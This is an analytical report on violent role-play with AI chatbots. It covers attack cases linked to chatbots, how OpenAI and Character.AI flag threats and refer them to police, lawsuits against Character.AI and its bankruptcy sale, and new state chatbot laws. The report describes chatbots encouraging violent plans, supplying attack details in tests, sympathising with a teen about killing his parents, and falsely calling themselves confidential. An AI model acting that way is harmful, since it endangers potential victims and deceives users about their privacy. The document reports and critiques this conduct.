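Direct evidence about chatbots comes mainly from interviews. Several threat assessment professionals told Mother Jones that high-risk cases involving chatbots were increasing. One described half a dozen recent cases, most involving workplaces, and thought getting technical information gave insecure people a feeling of power. Andrea Ringrose, who does this work in Vancouver, called the process "facilitated fixation". These professionals have seen confidential evidence, so their concern deserves some weight. But they meet only people who have already alarmed somebody, and have no comparison group of similar people who never used a chatbot.

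Chatbots are also so common that many attackers will have used one by coincidence. The Pew survey found that 64% of American teenagers have used a chatbot. At that rate, about six in ten teenage attackers would have used one even if chatbots had no effect on violence.

Experiments have so far measured what chatbots write, not what users then do. Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, said of its test that "within minutes, a user can move from a vague impulse" to a detailed plan, ASIS International reports. The test showed that a chatbot can supply the details within minutes. It couldn't show how this affects someone with a violent impulse, because the users were researchers who had no such impulse. No study seems to have followed real users to see whether those who role-play violence later become more violent. Attacks are so rare that such a study would probably have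 to measure hostility or threats instead.

### Four different accusations

Someone who blames a chatbot for an attack may mean that it supplied information, encouraged the attacker's intention, sustained a fixation, or only recorded what the attacker was thinking. The evidence for each of these claims varies a lot across the three main cases.

| Case | Supplied information | Encouraged an intention | Kept a fixation alive | Recorded an intention |
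|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chail | Very little | Yes | Possibly, for three weeks | Yes |
| Florida State University | Yes, according to the chat logs | OpenAI denies it | Unclear | Partly |
| Tumbler Ridge | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged, and plausible | Violent scenarios, yes |

The claim about information has the best support but the least to do with role-play. OpenAI's defence that the information in the answers was public is reasonable for a single question about a gun. It is much weaker for a conversation that had also covered suicide and the prosecution of school shooters, because a person who had heard all of that would have stopped answering.

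The evidence that a chatbot encouraged violence is clearest in Chail's case, where Sarai's messages survive and psychiatrists examined him. Even there, the encouragement at most strengthened a plan he already had.

The hardest accusation to prove is that a chatbot sustained a fixation, because that requires knowing whether the interest would have faded without it. Van Rootselaar also had other outlets, including, according to Israel National News, a game simulating a mass shooting on Roblox, a platform popular with children. If she rehearsed the attack dozens of times with ChatGPT, this accusation fits her case best. It is also the most relevant to character platforms, where users can replay a scene as often as they like.

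If a chatbot only recorded a user's intention to commit violence, it did no harm. But the company then had evidence of a possible attack, and its response to that evidence matters.

### From an automatic flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles threats in ChatGPT. Software, including classifiers and blocklists, scans conversations for signs of violence. When it flags a message, a trained employee reviews it together with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour. The reviewer can ban the user, dismiss the case or pass it on for a deeper investigation, in which mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI tells the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others.

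A platform also has milder options. A warning is easy to send and lets a novelist explain, though it may teach a real attacker to be more careful. If the user is 14, notifying his parents makes sense, because they can see whether he has become withdrawn or has access to a gun. But OpenAI describes its alerts to parents as a response to signs of acute distress, and a boy who calmly plans to hurt someone might show none.

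Platforms usually punish rule-breaking with a ban. This works well against someone who publishes characters that portray killers, but it is a poor response on its own to someone who may be planning a murder, because the company can no longer monitor the person and the danger remains.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI's scanning systems detected Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. She had described scenes of gun violence over several days. Human reviewers read the conversations, and employees debated whether to tell the police. According to Canadian court filings cited in *OpenAI is under scrutiny after two mass shooters used ChatGPT* (Bond, 2026), staff recommended doing so. The company's leaders decided that the case did not meet their threshold of "credible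 and imminent" risk, and OpenAI only banned the account.

The ban achieved very little because Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the attack (Dupré, *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice*, 2026). Canadian police have confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting (MCAC, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*, 2026).

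The automatic flag and the human review both worked, so this was mainly a failure of judgement. Much of it seems to have resulted from the threshold's requirement that danger be "imminent". A person who plans an attack for eight months isn't an imminent danger for most of that time, so the threshold excluded the period when the police or a doctor would have had the most time to help.

It is unclear whether a report would have saved anyone. The police already knew Van Rootselaar. Mother Jones describes involuntary hospital treatment, a fire at her home in 2023, and guns that officers had taken from the house and later returned. None of this prevented the attack, and one more report might not have either. But the police didn't know about the chats and OpenAI didn't know about the hospital treatment or the guns, and all of this information together would have been much more alarming than what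 either of them had.

OpenAI told the Canadian government in February 2026 that it would now report an account like the mass shooter's to the police. It can now consider a referral even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry" that the company hadn't alerted the police. Turki (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* that British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

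The Florida case raises the same issue, but Bond says it isn't known whether OpenAI's systems flagged the suspect's account before the shooting.

### Why role-play produces more false alarms

People act out wars and murder mysteries on role-play platforms, so a description of a shooting there is weaker evidence that the user plans real violence than it would be in a conversation with an assistant, where such descriptions are unusual.

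Suppose an assistant and a character platform each have 10 million users, including ten who are planning an attack. On each service, the software flags nine of the ten planners. It also flags 0.1% of innocent users on the assistant and 2% on the character platform, because many more users write violent scenes there. Human reviewers then dismiss 99% of the flagged innocent users and, we generously assume, never dismiss a real planner.

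| | Assistant | Character platform |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent users flagged | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Review time at five minutes each | 830 hours | 16,700 hours |
| Innocent users reported to police | 100 | 2,000 |
| Real planners reported | 9 | 9 |

The police would visit about 11 innocent people for every real planner on the assistant, and 222 on the character platform. The rates behind these ratios are invented, and real planners are probably rarer, which would raise both ratios. The platform's size is realistic, however. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that a US Justice Department filing put Character.AI's monthly users at 12 million.

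Platforms could ignore violence that stays inside the story and look for real names, dates and other signs of planning. This would remove most of the false alarms, but it would also make it easier for a user to hide a real plan in a story. Even a careful reviewer would have found Chail's case difficult. He named a real target, but the Queen also appears in much fiction, and he presented himself as a character from *Star Wars*.

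### Wrongful visits and missed warnings

A false report can do serious harm, for example by bringing armed officers to the home of a 15-year-old who wrote a story about a shooting at her school. Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces "lots of false alarms" and that the police have often responded badly to real threats. OpenAI has also said that unnecessary police involvement can distress families.

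People with violent thoughts may also stop writing about them if they expect the police to read their chats. Some of these people use the chatbot to calm down and could lose that help.

In a Florida case described in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026), Anthropic's software flagged a woman's conversations with Claude, in which she had allegedly written about a plan to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. After an employee read them, the company judged the threat credible and informed the local police, who arrested her. She now faces a felony charge for making a written threat. According to the sheriff, she said she had used Claude like a "diary". Anthropic may have prevented a shooting or turned a private outburst into a criminal case. Reporting her was still the right decision given the named target and explicit plan, because the company couldn't safely wait to find out whether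 she meant it.

Character platforms have made the privacy problem worse by giving users false expectations of confidentiality. Smalley reports that when users asked Character.AI's chatbot whether their chats were private, it described itself as "a safe, confidential space". A teenager who believed this could reasonably feel deceived if an employee read her chats, let alone if a company bought them.

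Missed warnings are rarer than false alarms but can lead to many deaths, so some wrongful reports are worth accepting. The acceptable number depends on what happens after a report. Making 2,000 armed visits to reach nine people planning violence would be intolerable, but 2,000 phone calls from a trained counsellor might not be. Uncertain cases are best sent to a threat assessment team, in which mental health and police specialists work together. The team can ask the school and the family what else they have noticed before anyone visits the home. A platform could then report more cases earlier and call the police directly only about explicit threats.

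### Character.AI's monitoring and risk scores

Character.AI has revealed much less about its procedure than OpenAI has. The guidelines that ConductAtlas archived don't explain what evidence leads to a ban or a report to the police, so a horror writer can't tell what might get her reported.

In October 2025, Australia's regulator, eSafety, sent notices requiring the companies behind Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi to explain their safety systems and how they protect children (eSafety, *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*).

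Character.AI doesn't seem to have published how it calculated the risk scores that were put up for sale with its other user data, what kinds of risk they covered, or what score would lead an employee to read a chat.

In principle, a score for each user is a good way to detect rehearsal because it can add up signs from many chats. A boy who acts out the same school attack on 20 evenings would get a high score, but so would a girl who writes 20 chapters of a crime novel. The score should therefore decide only whose chats a person reads first, and it should fall if no further signs appear. The company should also delete old scores. Otherwise, anyone who buys the data gets a list of people whom software once flagged as risky, without the context of their chats or any way for them to object.

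### The gun violence campaigns

In June 2026, members of the US House gun violence task force wrote to OpenAI and Google DeepMind to ask what the companies were doing about these risks, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Reps. Valerie Foushee, Mike Thompson, Gun Violence Prevention Task Force* (2026). By October, the campaign group Everytown for Gun Safety had published a report claiming that AI is making mass shootings worse. WVOC's *AI Report* (2026) notes that Everytown highlighted the Florida State University case and called for better safeguards. That case is good evidence that a chatbot can help with an attack, but it can't show that AI has made attacks more frequent or deadlier.

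The most specific demands came on 3 December, when Prosecutors Against Gun Violence sent letters signed by 21 American prosecutors to ten companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Character.AI. AsiaOne's *US prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) lists the safeguards they want. The prosecutors say chatbots should withhold information that helps people commit gun violence, and switch to a "crisis protocol" when a user combines an interest in guns with violent or suicidal intent. They also want companies to have people review high-risk conversations about guns, refer serious threats to the police or mental health crisis teams, publish their gun policies in one place, and keep auditing those policies.

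The letters have no legal force. Two of their three examples are suicides, including Sewell Setzer's, and only the third, Tumbler Ridge, involved violence against others. The prosecutors also complained that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police. OpenAI's April statement commits it to notifying the police of imminent and credible risks, but the company decides which risks qualify, as it did in June 2025.

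Most of these demands would suit a character platform as well as an assistant. Withholding real instructions for obtaining a gun, for example, would hardly affect a story. The crisis protocol is harder to apply, because the prosecutors want it to stay on even if the user says that the conversation is only role-play. That closes an obvious loophole on ChatGPT, but an interest in guns combined with violent intent is common in fiction such as Westerns, so on a character platform the protocol would end the story for many innocent users.

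A platform could apply the protocol only to what users say about themselves, not to what they say about the characters they play. But if a user is planning real violence, breaking off the role-play also removes a character he trusts. Replika would have had grounds to do this to Chail on 17 December, when he told Sarai that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. Sarai had already told him that his purpose was to live. Breaking off the role-play might have led him to see a doctor, or left him alone, still with the crossbow.

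## Lawsuits against platforms and the bankruptcy of Character.AI

The 21 prosecutors who wrote to chatbot companies about gun violence could only ask for safeguards. Parents had been trying to make Character.AI adopt safeguards through lawsuits since October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued over her son's death. The families settled their cases, and the company filed for bankruptcy two years after Garcia sued. American courts have therefore answered very few of the legal questions about violent role-play.

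### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III died on 28 February 2024, aged 14. He had started using Character.AI in April 2023 and mostly talked to characters from *Game of Thrones*. His parents took him to a therapist, who didn't know about the chatbots and blamed social media. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company behind the app, along with its two founders and Google. Her case produced the most detailed ruling so far on whether a character platform can be liable for what happens to its users, although it wasn't about violence towards others.

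Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida signed that ruling, *Order* (2025), on 20 May 2025. (It misprints the year of Sewell's death as 2025.) The defendants had asked her to dismiss the case before any evidence was heard. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy, so the order is not evidence that the allegations were correct.

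Conway let most of the claims continue, including those for a defective product, negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices. She also kept Google in the case. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the app and supplied computing power tailored to it, and that it knew the dangers from its own research. Conway thought this could make Google liable both as the maker of a component and for aiding the startup.

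The judge rejected one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts usually require physical contact for this claim, and the outrageous conduct must be aimed at the person suing or happen in front of them. Garcia learned of the chats only after her son's death. The same reasoning would probably defeat a similar claim in Florida by a father like Drew Crecente, because whoever made the character of his daughter was addressing strangers on the internet and may never have thought of him.

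### Whether a chatbot's output is speech

The company's main defence was the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. AEI, a Washington think tank, quotes the company's argument that courts have consistently dismissed such claims against media companies, including claims over "speech that allegedly caused a minor to commit suicide or homicide". Those decisions make sense, because if novelists had to pay whenever a reader copied a murder, hardly anyone could afford to publish crime fiction.

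Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. She compared the company to a beer seller who had challenged a law on behalf of the young men the law stopped from buying beer. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had likened its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained how they were alike.

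Speech has to express something, and Conway doubted that a language model's words do. She borrowed an example from Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett. Someone who programs a website to delete posts supporting a particular view has chosen what the site will express. If the owner only tells an AI model to remove "hateful" posts, and the model works out which ones those are, it is much less clear that a human has made that choice.

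Conway left open whether language models are speech, although Courthouse News reported that she had said they are not. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary from the American free-speech group FIRE, criticises her analysis as "cursory", and the criticism has some merit. One person wrote Captain Tam's definition, and another types half of his story. Those contributions are human expression even if the model's lines aren't, and a court that shut down the chat would be restricting them too.

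Whether courts treat chatbot role-play like a video game matters more for violence than for sex, because states have much more freedom to keep sexual material from children. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the case Conway cited on video games, the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent games to minors. If a court treated role-play the same way, parents suing over a stabbing scene would face the same First Amendment obstacle as California did.

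Defendants can't automatically appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, and this one settled first. No appeals court ruled on the point.

### A faulty app or a harmful idea

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay for the harm a defective product causes even if it was careful. Character.AI replied that it offered a service, not a product. Courts also generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products, and Conway cited several cases about violent entertainment that failed for this reason. In one, a mother blamed a video game for inspiring a player to stab her son. Another concerned games, films and websites that had allegedly led a customer to kill, and a third concerned *Dungeons & Dragons*. These cases are the closest precedents for violent role-play, and they favour the platforms.

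Conway avoided them by separating the app from the ideas in it. A Florida court had already treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in a case where it had allegedly distracted a driver who then hit someone. Garcia similarly complained, among other things, that Character.AI didn't confirm users' ages, offered no proper way to report problems, and gave users no way to exclude indecent content. Conway ruled that the app was a product insofar as the claims arose from defects like these rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app".

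This distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, because its design choices can consist entirely of words. Garcia, for example, also listed as a defect that the characters imitate human habits such as saying "uhm". The distinction still helps sort the incidents on Character.AI. A mother who sued because Captain Tam had threatened her daughter with a knife would be complaining about an idea in a story, but if she sued because the company had emailed a 14-year-old an invitation to re-enact the Belgrade massacre, her complaint would be about a notification system that ignored the age on the account. The voice mode gave out what the text filter had blocked, which is an even clearer defect.

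She would then have to prove that the defect caused an injury, and there is little evidence that such defects cause violence towards others. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman warns that early wins like Garcia's might give plaintiffs "false hope", but thinks it equally possible that such suits will overrun the AI industry. Neither happened here, and Character.AI settled with several families in January 2026. Dupré says the company did not disclose the amount. The court formally dismissed Garcia's case that October.

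### The Texas suit

The suit most directly about violence is the *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas’ Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024), which two Texas mothers filed on 9 December 2024. One mother's son, J.F., was 17, and the other's daughter, B.R., was 11. The complaint alleges that characters encouraged J.F. to harm himself, turned him against his parents and his church, and drew him into sexual role-play.

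J.F. had complained to a character that his parents limited his screen time. The character allegedly replied that it could understand why some children kill their parents. The complaint first describes this as telling him that murder was "a reasonable response" and later, in a heading, as encouraging him to commit it. Saying that one understands why some children kill their parents is different from calling murder reasonable, and very different from telling a boy to do it, but it was still a terrible thing to write to an angry teenager about his own parents.

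The wording would matter a great deal if the case depended on free speech. The First Amendment protects incitement unless it is aimed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to do so, and a remark about understanding other children would probably not meet that test. Under product liability, the mothers could instead argue that the defect was the model's tendency to agree with users about whatever angers them. Researchers have since measured that tendency, including in the tests of Replika with simulated users.

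Texas law also requires plaintiffs who allege a defective design to show that a safer design was feasible. The mothers said a safer design was feasible at little or no extra cost. Claude's results in the CCDH and CNN tests would partly support this claim, although those tests took place a year after the mothers sued and Claude wasn't playing a character.

Besides their claims about the design, the mothers accused the company of negligence, deceptive trade practices and collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, and accused Google of helping. They asked the court to take Character.AI offline until it fixed the dangers.

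The company's terms of service were a further obstacle. J.F.'s mother told a Senate committee in September 2025 that Character.AI had pushed her case into private arbitration. She said the company argued that her son had accepted the terms at 15 and that they capped its liability at $100. Minors can usually cancel contracts, and the complaint cancelled J.F.'s on his behalf while he was still under 18. The Texas case was settled with others in January 2026, apparently without any court deciding whether a platform is liable for a remark like the one about parents. The app stayed online, but by then the company had stopped minors from chatting freely.

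### Who writes a character's reply

When a user writes a character's definition and the company's model writes the character's replies, it is unclear who the author is. The answer determines whether the company can use Section 230, a 1996 law that bars American courts from treating a website as the publisher of information somebody else provided. Facebook, for example, generally cannot be held liable for a libel in a user's post, although a newspaper can be liable for one on its letters page.

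The law counts anyone as a provider who is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a text can have more than one provider. The Texas mothers tried to preempt this defence by calling Character.AI an information content provider in their complaint and describing the characters as programmed and controlled "solely" by the company.

"Solely" is too strong, since a creator can write a long and detailed definition. Garcia's version was more careful. She alleged that user-made characters "rely primarily" on the company's programming and training data, which Conway accepted for the purposes of her order. For the many characters that seem to consist of a name and a greeting, this is surely right. Conway never discussed Section 230, however, and no court seems to have decided how it applies to a character platform. Different parts of the service might get different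 answers:

| What the user receives | Who wrote it | Does Section 230 protect the platform? |
|---|---|---|
| A page with a murdered girl's name, photograph and greeting | The creator | Probably |
| A reply in which Tam repeats a threat from his definition | The creator, through the model | Unclear |
| A reply urging the user to hurt a real person, with nothing similar in the definition | The model | Probably not |
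| An email promoting a massacre re-enactment | The company wrote the email, the creator wrote the scene | Courts disagree |

When a website and a user both contribute to content, many courts ask whether the website contributed materially to what makes it unlawful. If the model produced the harmful part, Character.AI would have a weak argument that the model is a neutral tool for developing what users give it. During a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not cover AI-generated content, but his remarks are not binding.

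It is less certain whether Section 230 protects platforms' recommendations. A federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that TikTok's choice of videos for a child was the company's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't cover. Other appeals courts have ruled that Section 230 does protect recommendations.

A platform's two main defences can also conflict. If it claims a character's replies as its own protected speech, it cannot easily argue that somebody else wrote them. Character.AI avoided this conflict in Garcia's case by relying on its users' right to receive the words, whoever the speaker was.

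The law is unlikely to satisfy families who object to characters modelled on killers and their victims. Their main grievance is usually the page itself, where Section 230 gives the platform its strongest protection. Section 230 has an exception for intellectual property, but appeals courts disagree about whether it covers the right to control one's name and likeness. Section 230 does not protect the person who made the page, but that person may be an anonymous 15-year-old. A teenager whom a character has encouraged to attack someone would have a better claim against the company, because the encouragement came from its model.

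### Kentucky's suit

Kentucky sued Character Technologies on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) calls it the first state lawsuit over harm from chatbots. A month earlier, 42 attorneys general had written to more than a dozen technology companies about chatbots that flatter users or feed their delusions.

State AG Report's *Kentucky AG Moves to Shut Down Unsafe AI Chats* says the platform allegedly exposed children to violence, sexual content, drugs and self-harm. The state says the company lacked effective age checks, parental controls and filters. The state is also suing under Kentucky's data protection act, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) describes a further allegation that the company used minors' emotional disclosures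 to improve its model and concealed this.

Unlike a family, a state never accepted the terms of service, so the company can't send its case to arbitration. A state can also argue that the company misled parents about the app's safety, without having to prove that a chatbot caused a particular death or assault. Consumer protection law is therefore a better fit for violent role-play than an injury claim, since the failures are well documented, unlike the injuries. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (May 2026) suggested that the case might signal a wave of enforcement.

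Kentucky also obtained user numbers. Bot Mutiny reports that the other states, citing Kentucky's complaint, say the company's own records show more than 21.6 million American accounts. If the count of over 2.1 million registered minors comes from the same records, as seems likely, Character.AI would find it hard to argue that it didn't know how many minors had registered.

### The bankruptcy and the auction

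Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises the repayment of its debts or the sale of its assets. The lawsuits contributed to the company's financial trouble, but Dupré reports that, besides having large legal fees, it spent far more on running the chatbots than it earned from them.

The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) announced that the company wanted to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. A buyer on these terms gets the app without the old debts and, generally, without the lawsuits over what the app did before the sale. A family whose child was harmed in 2025 and who hadn't yet sued might only be able to claim a share of the sale proceeds. This makes Conway's decision to keep Google in the case more important, because Google can still pay. Kentucky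 can probably continue its suit, since bankruptcy doesn't normally stop a state from enforcing its laws, but it would have to claim any penalties alongside the other creditors.

Disney, which had sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter a year earlier, made the opening bid for some of the assets. On 14 November Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as an opening bidder for the platform itself. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, found that the LLC had been registered only the day before. The LLC offered $10 million in cash and would take on certain liabilities.

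Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's backer secret, arguing that disclosure would reveal the backer's investment strategy. Judge Brendan Shannon approved the opening bid only on the condition that the company name the backer. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to Dupré's *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026).

The company announced the results of the auction on 2 December. Smirks and Pangs won the platform, the brand and the AI models with a bid that the company valued at over $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. If Smirks and Pangs drops out, Immersive Holdings can buy the platform instead. Disney will pay $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology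 and for some of the company's legal claims. The two winning bids together come to about 2% of what Google paid in 2024, though Google's deal also included hiring the founders.

### The minors' chats

The strongest opposition came from the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia, who objected to the sale of users' chats. The chats came from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Hong reports that the original agreement did not require the buyer to keep the existing privacy protections or limit how it could use or pass on the data. The buyer would also not have to delete a user's chats on request, according to Duncan (2026) in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character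 AI Users’ Private Chats*, a statement from Oregon's justice department.

*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* rejects the description of the deal as a sale to a data buyer. The company says the chats are moving with the platform so that adults can keep their accounts and histories, and that no under-18s' accounts or data will go to Smirks and Pangs.

If the company keeps this promise, it will meet the states' most urgent objection, but the promise could still leave out two groups. The first is minors who registered as adults, whose accounts will transfer unless the age model has identified them as minors. The second is users who have since turned 18. A girl who joined at 14 in 2022 is now 18, and the company's statement doesn't say what will happen to the chats she wrote at 14. The states asked the court to protect chats that users created "when they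 were minors", which would include hers. To do that, the company would have to check the dates of her messages as well as her current age, which shouldn't be difficult.

The main danger with violent role-play is that people will read it without its context. A page in which a boy pretends to kill his classmates would look very different to an employer or a blackmailer than it did to him, and someone could use the risk scores that the company attached to accounts to find it quickly.

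Removing accounts also leaves the models unchanged. Character.AI states in its documentation that it trains its models on users' chats, and Jones points out that a model can retain personal information and sometimes reveal it. Nobody outside the company knows whether Sewell Setzer's chats were among the training data. The states asked the judge to exclude models trained on the sensitive data, citing cases in which the Federal Trade Commission had forced companies to destroy their models. One of these cases, from 2022, involved a weight-loss app that had collected data from children under 13.

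Destroying the models would hurt the buyer, but perhaps less than it would have two years ago. Character.AI has built on open-source models since 2025, so a new owner could start again from one and train it only on adults' chats. The company reportedly told the buyer that it had records of where each model's training data came from, which would help a court decide which models were affected.

### What binds the new owner

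Character.AI banned open-ended chat for under-18s under pressure from lawsuits and regulators, but no court ordered it to. Unless the judge or a statute prevents it, Smirks and Pangs could let teenagers back in, and it has a reason to want more users because the platform has never covered its costs. The settlements with the families may include safety promises, but their terms are secret, and the promises might not bind a buyer in a sale free and clear of claims.

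The company says that Smirks and Pangs is committed to its "high safety and privacy standards". This statement offers some protection, because a new owner that advertised those standards and then dropped them would risk a lawsuit for deceiving customers. But it is much weaker than a condition in the sale order, which a judge could enforce directly. Under those same standards, characters of mass killers stayed on the site for years.

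According to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026), privacy promises to users end when the sale closes unless Judge Shannon writes them into his order. American bankruptcy law gives him a way to do so. If a company has told customers that it won't hand over their personal data, it can sell the data in bankruptcy only after an independent privacy ombudsman has advised the court and the court has considered whether the sale would break other laws. When the genetic testing company 23andMe went through this process in 2025, the buyer agreed to keep the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data.

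An official appointed the ombudsman, Lucy Thomson, on 18 November, less than three weeks before the hearing. Jones argues that this is too fast and that the judge should pause the sale of the data and models until someone establishes how the company built them. A chatbot platform loses users and value during a delay, and the creditors would bear that loss. The judge could avoid most of that loss by approving the transfer of the app and the adult accounts while holding back the disputed data.

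The states also want the safeguards to move with the app. They told the court that "the platform itself cannot be transferred" without the protections that state consumer and chatbot laws require. Those laws would apply to the new owner anyway, but a condition in the court's order would spare each state from bringing its own suit. The court scheduled a hearing on both sales for 7 and 8 December 2026, and no ruling seems to be public yet. If the judge approves the sales, the company expects to hand over the platform at the end of that month.

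## What laws and regulators require

Character.AI's eventual owner will have to obey chatbot laws that did not exist when Megan Garcia sued. Twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots by 1 September 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws' common themes are telling users that they are talking to software, protecting minors, responding to users in crisis, and stopping chatbots from posing as licensed professionals. Most of the laws barely address violence towards other people.

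### California's two laws

California's first law has been in force since January 2026. It applies to any chatbot that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over several conversations. The law covers Captain Tam and places the duties on the platform, not on the user who wrote him. A video game character who can talk only about the game is exempt.

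California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires every platform to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users at risk to a crisis line. If a platform knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the minor that the character is AI, suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable steps to stop the character from producing sexual images or telling the minor to have sex. The law does not address violence towards others.

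A second California bill that year, AB 1064, did cover violence. It would have kept children from using any companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging them to engage in self-harm or violence, according to the California Legislature's (2025) summary. Child advocates thought it protected children better than SB 243 (CalMatters, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, fearing that it might amount to a total ban for minors, but he promised to work on another bill the following year, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

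The result was Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. From July 2027, it requires platforms that admit children to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot encouraging a child to "cause physical or severe emotional harm to others" (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). This is a sensible limit because it would still allow Tam to fight off pirates but not to urge a boy to hurt his classmates.

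Other parts of Adam's Law may restrict characters modelled on killers just as much. A chatbot must not simulate romantic interest in a child or flatter the child excessively, which would rule out most of the characters presented as boyfriends. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child can chat for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day, and the app can't send push notifications. CalMatters (2026) reproduces earlier drafts that included punitive damages and a general duty not to expose minors to unreasonable risk, both of which the legislature dropped.

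The law is much weaker on threats. It requires a platform to act if it finds a "credible and imminent" threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the platform will have to alert the parents, but the text of the law lets it connect the child directly to a crisis line instead. If a child threatens to kill someone else, the law doesn't require the platform to do either. Even if legislators had included such threats, the word "imminent" would have caused the same problem it caused at OpenAI before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

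California may also require less protection for minors in the first half of 2027 than it does now, although the suicide protocol stays in place. Adam's Law deletes the duties towards known minors in SB 243 without setting a later date for the deletion, so they should end on 1 January 2027, when most new Californian laws take effect. The duties that replace them start in July.

### New York bans characters without mentioning violence

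New York has had a law on AI companions since November 2025. *N.Y. General Business § 1701* (2026) requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) also requires them to notify users that they aren't talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, according to National Law Review's *New York Enacts Legislation Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and AI Companions*.

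New York State Assembly's *A. 6767* (2025), an earlier bill for the same part of the state's code, would also have required a protocol for "possible physical harm to others expressed by a user", but the enacted law leaves this out. Futurism's reporters tested almost exactly this situation when they typed that they wanted to kill their classmates, and the platform did nothing.

A second, much stricter New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve features that companies may not offer to minors, including flattery, sexual content and encouragement to keep secrets. The list does not include violence towards others, but its first item is any output suggesting that the chatbot is a "real or fictional individual or character that is human", is alive or has human emotions.

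Read literally, this bans role-play with human characters for everyone under 18 in New York. A chatbot playing a Columbine gunman would be illegal because it pretends to be a person, regardless of the character's violence. The same would apply to chatbots playing Captain Tam, Macbeth or Göring on trial. The exemptions cover customer service, narrow research or efficiency tools, and software for a company's own staff, so a history teacher would have trouble fitting a character into any of them.

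Jim Steyer, who runs Common Sense Media, called New York's law "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in ..." (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, objected that several of its categories are broad or undefined, leaving it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". They may both be right. A court or the attorney general could read the first category as covering only chatbots that deceive children about what they are, but another category already covers deception.

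### Other states and the federal government

Nine more state laws start in 2027, Oregon's and Washington's on 1 January. *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) covers these two alongside SB 243. In all three, the safety protocol is about suicide and self-harm, though Washington's also includes eating disorders. Washington also requires platforms to remind minors every hour that the chatbot isn't human.

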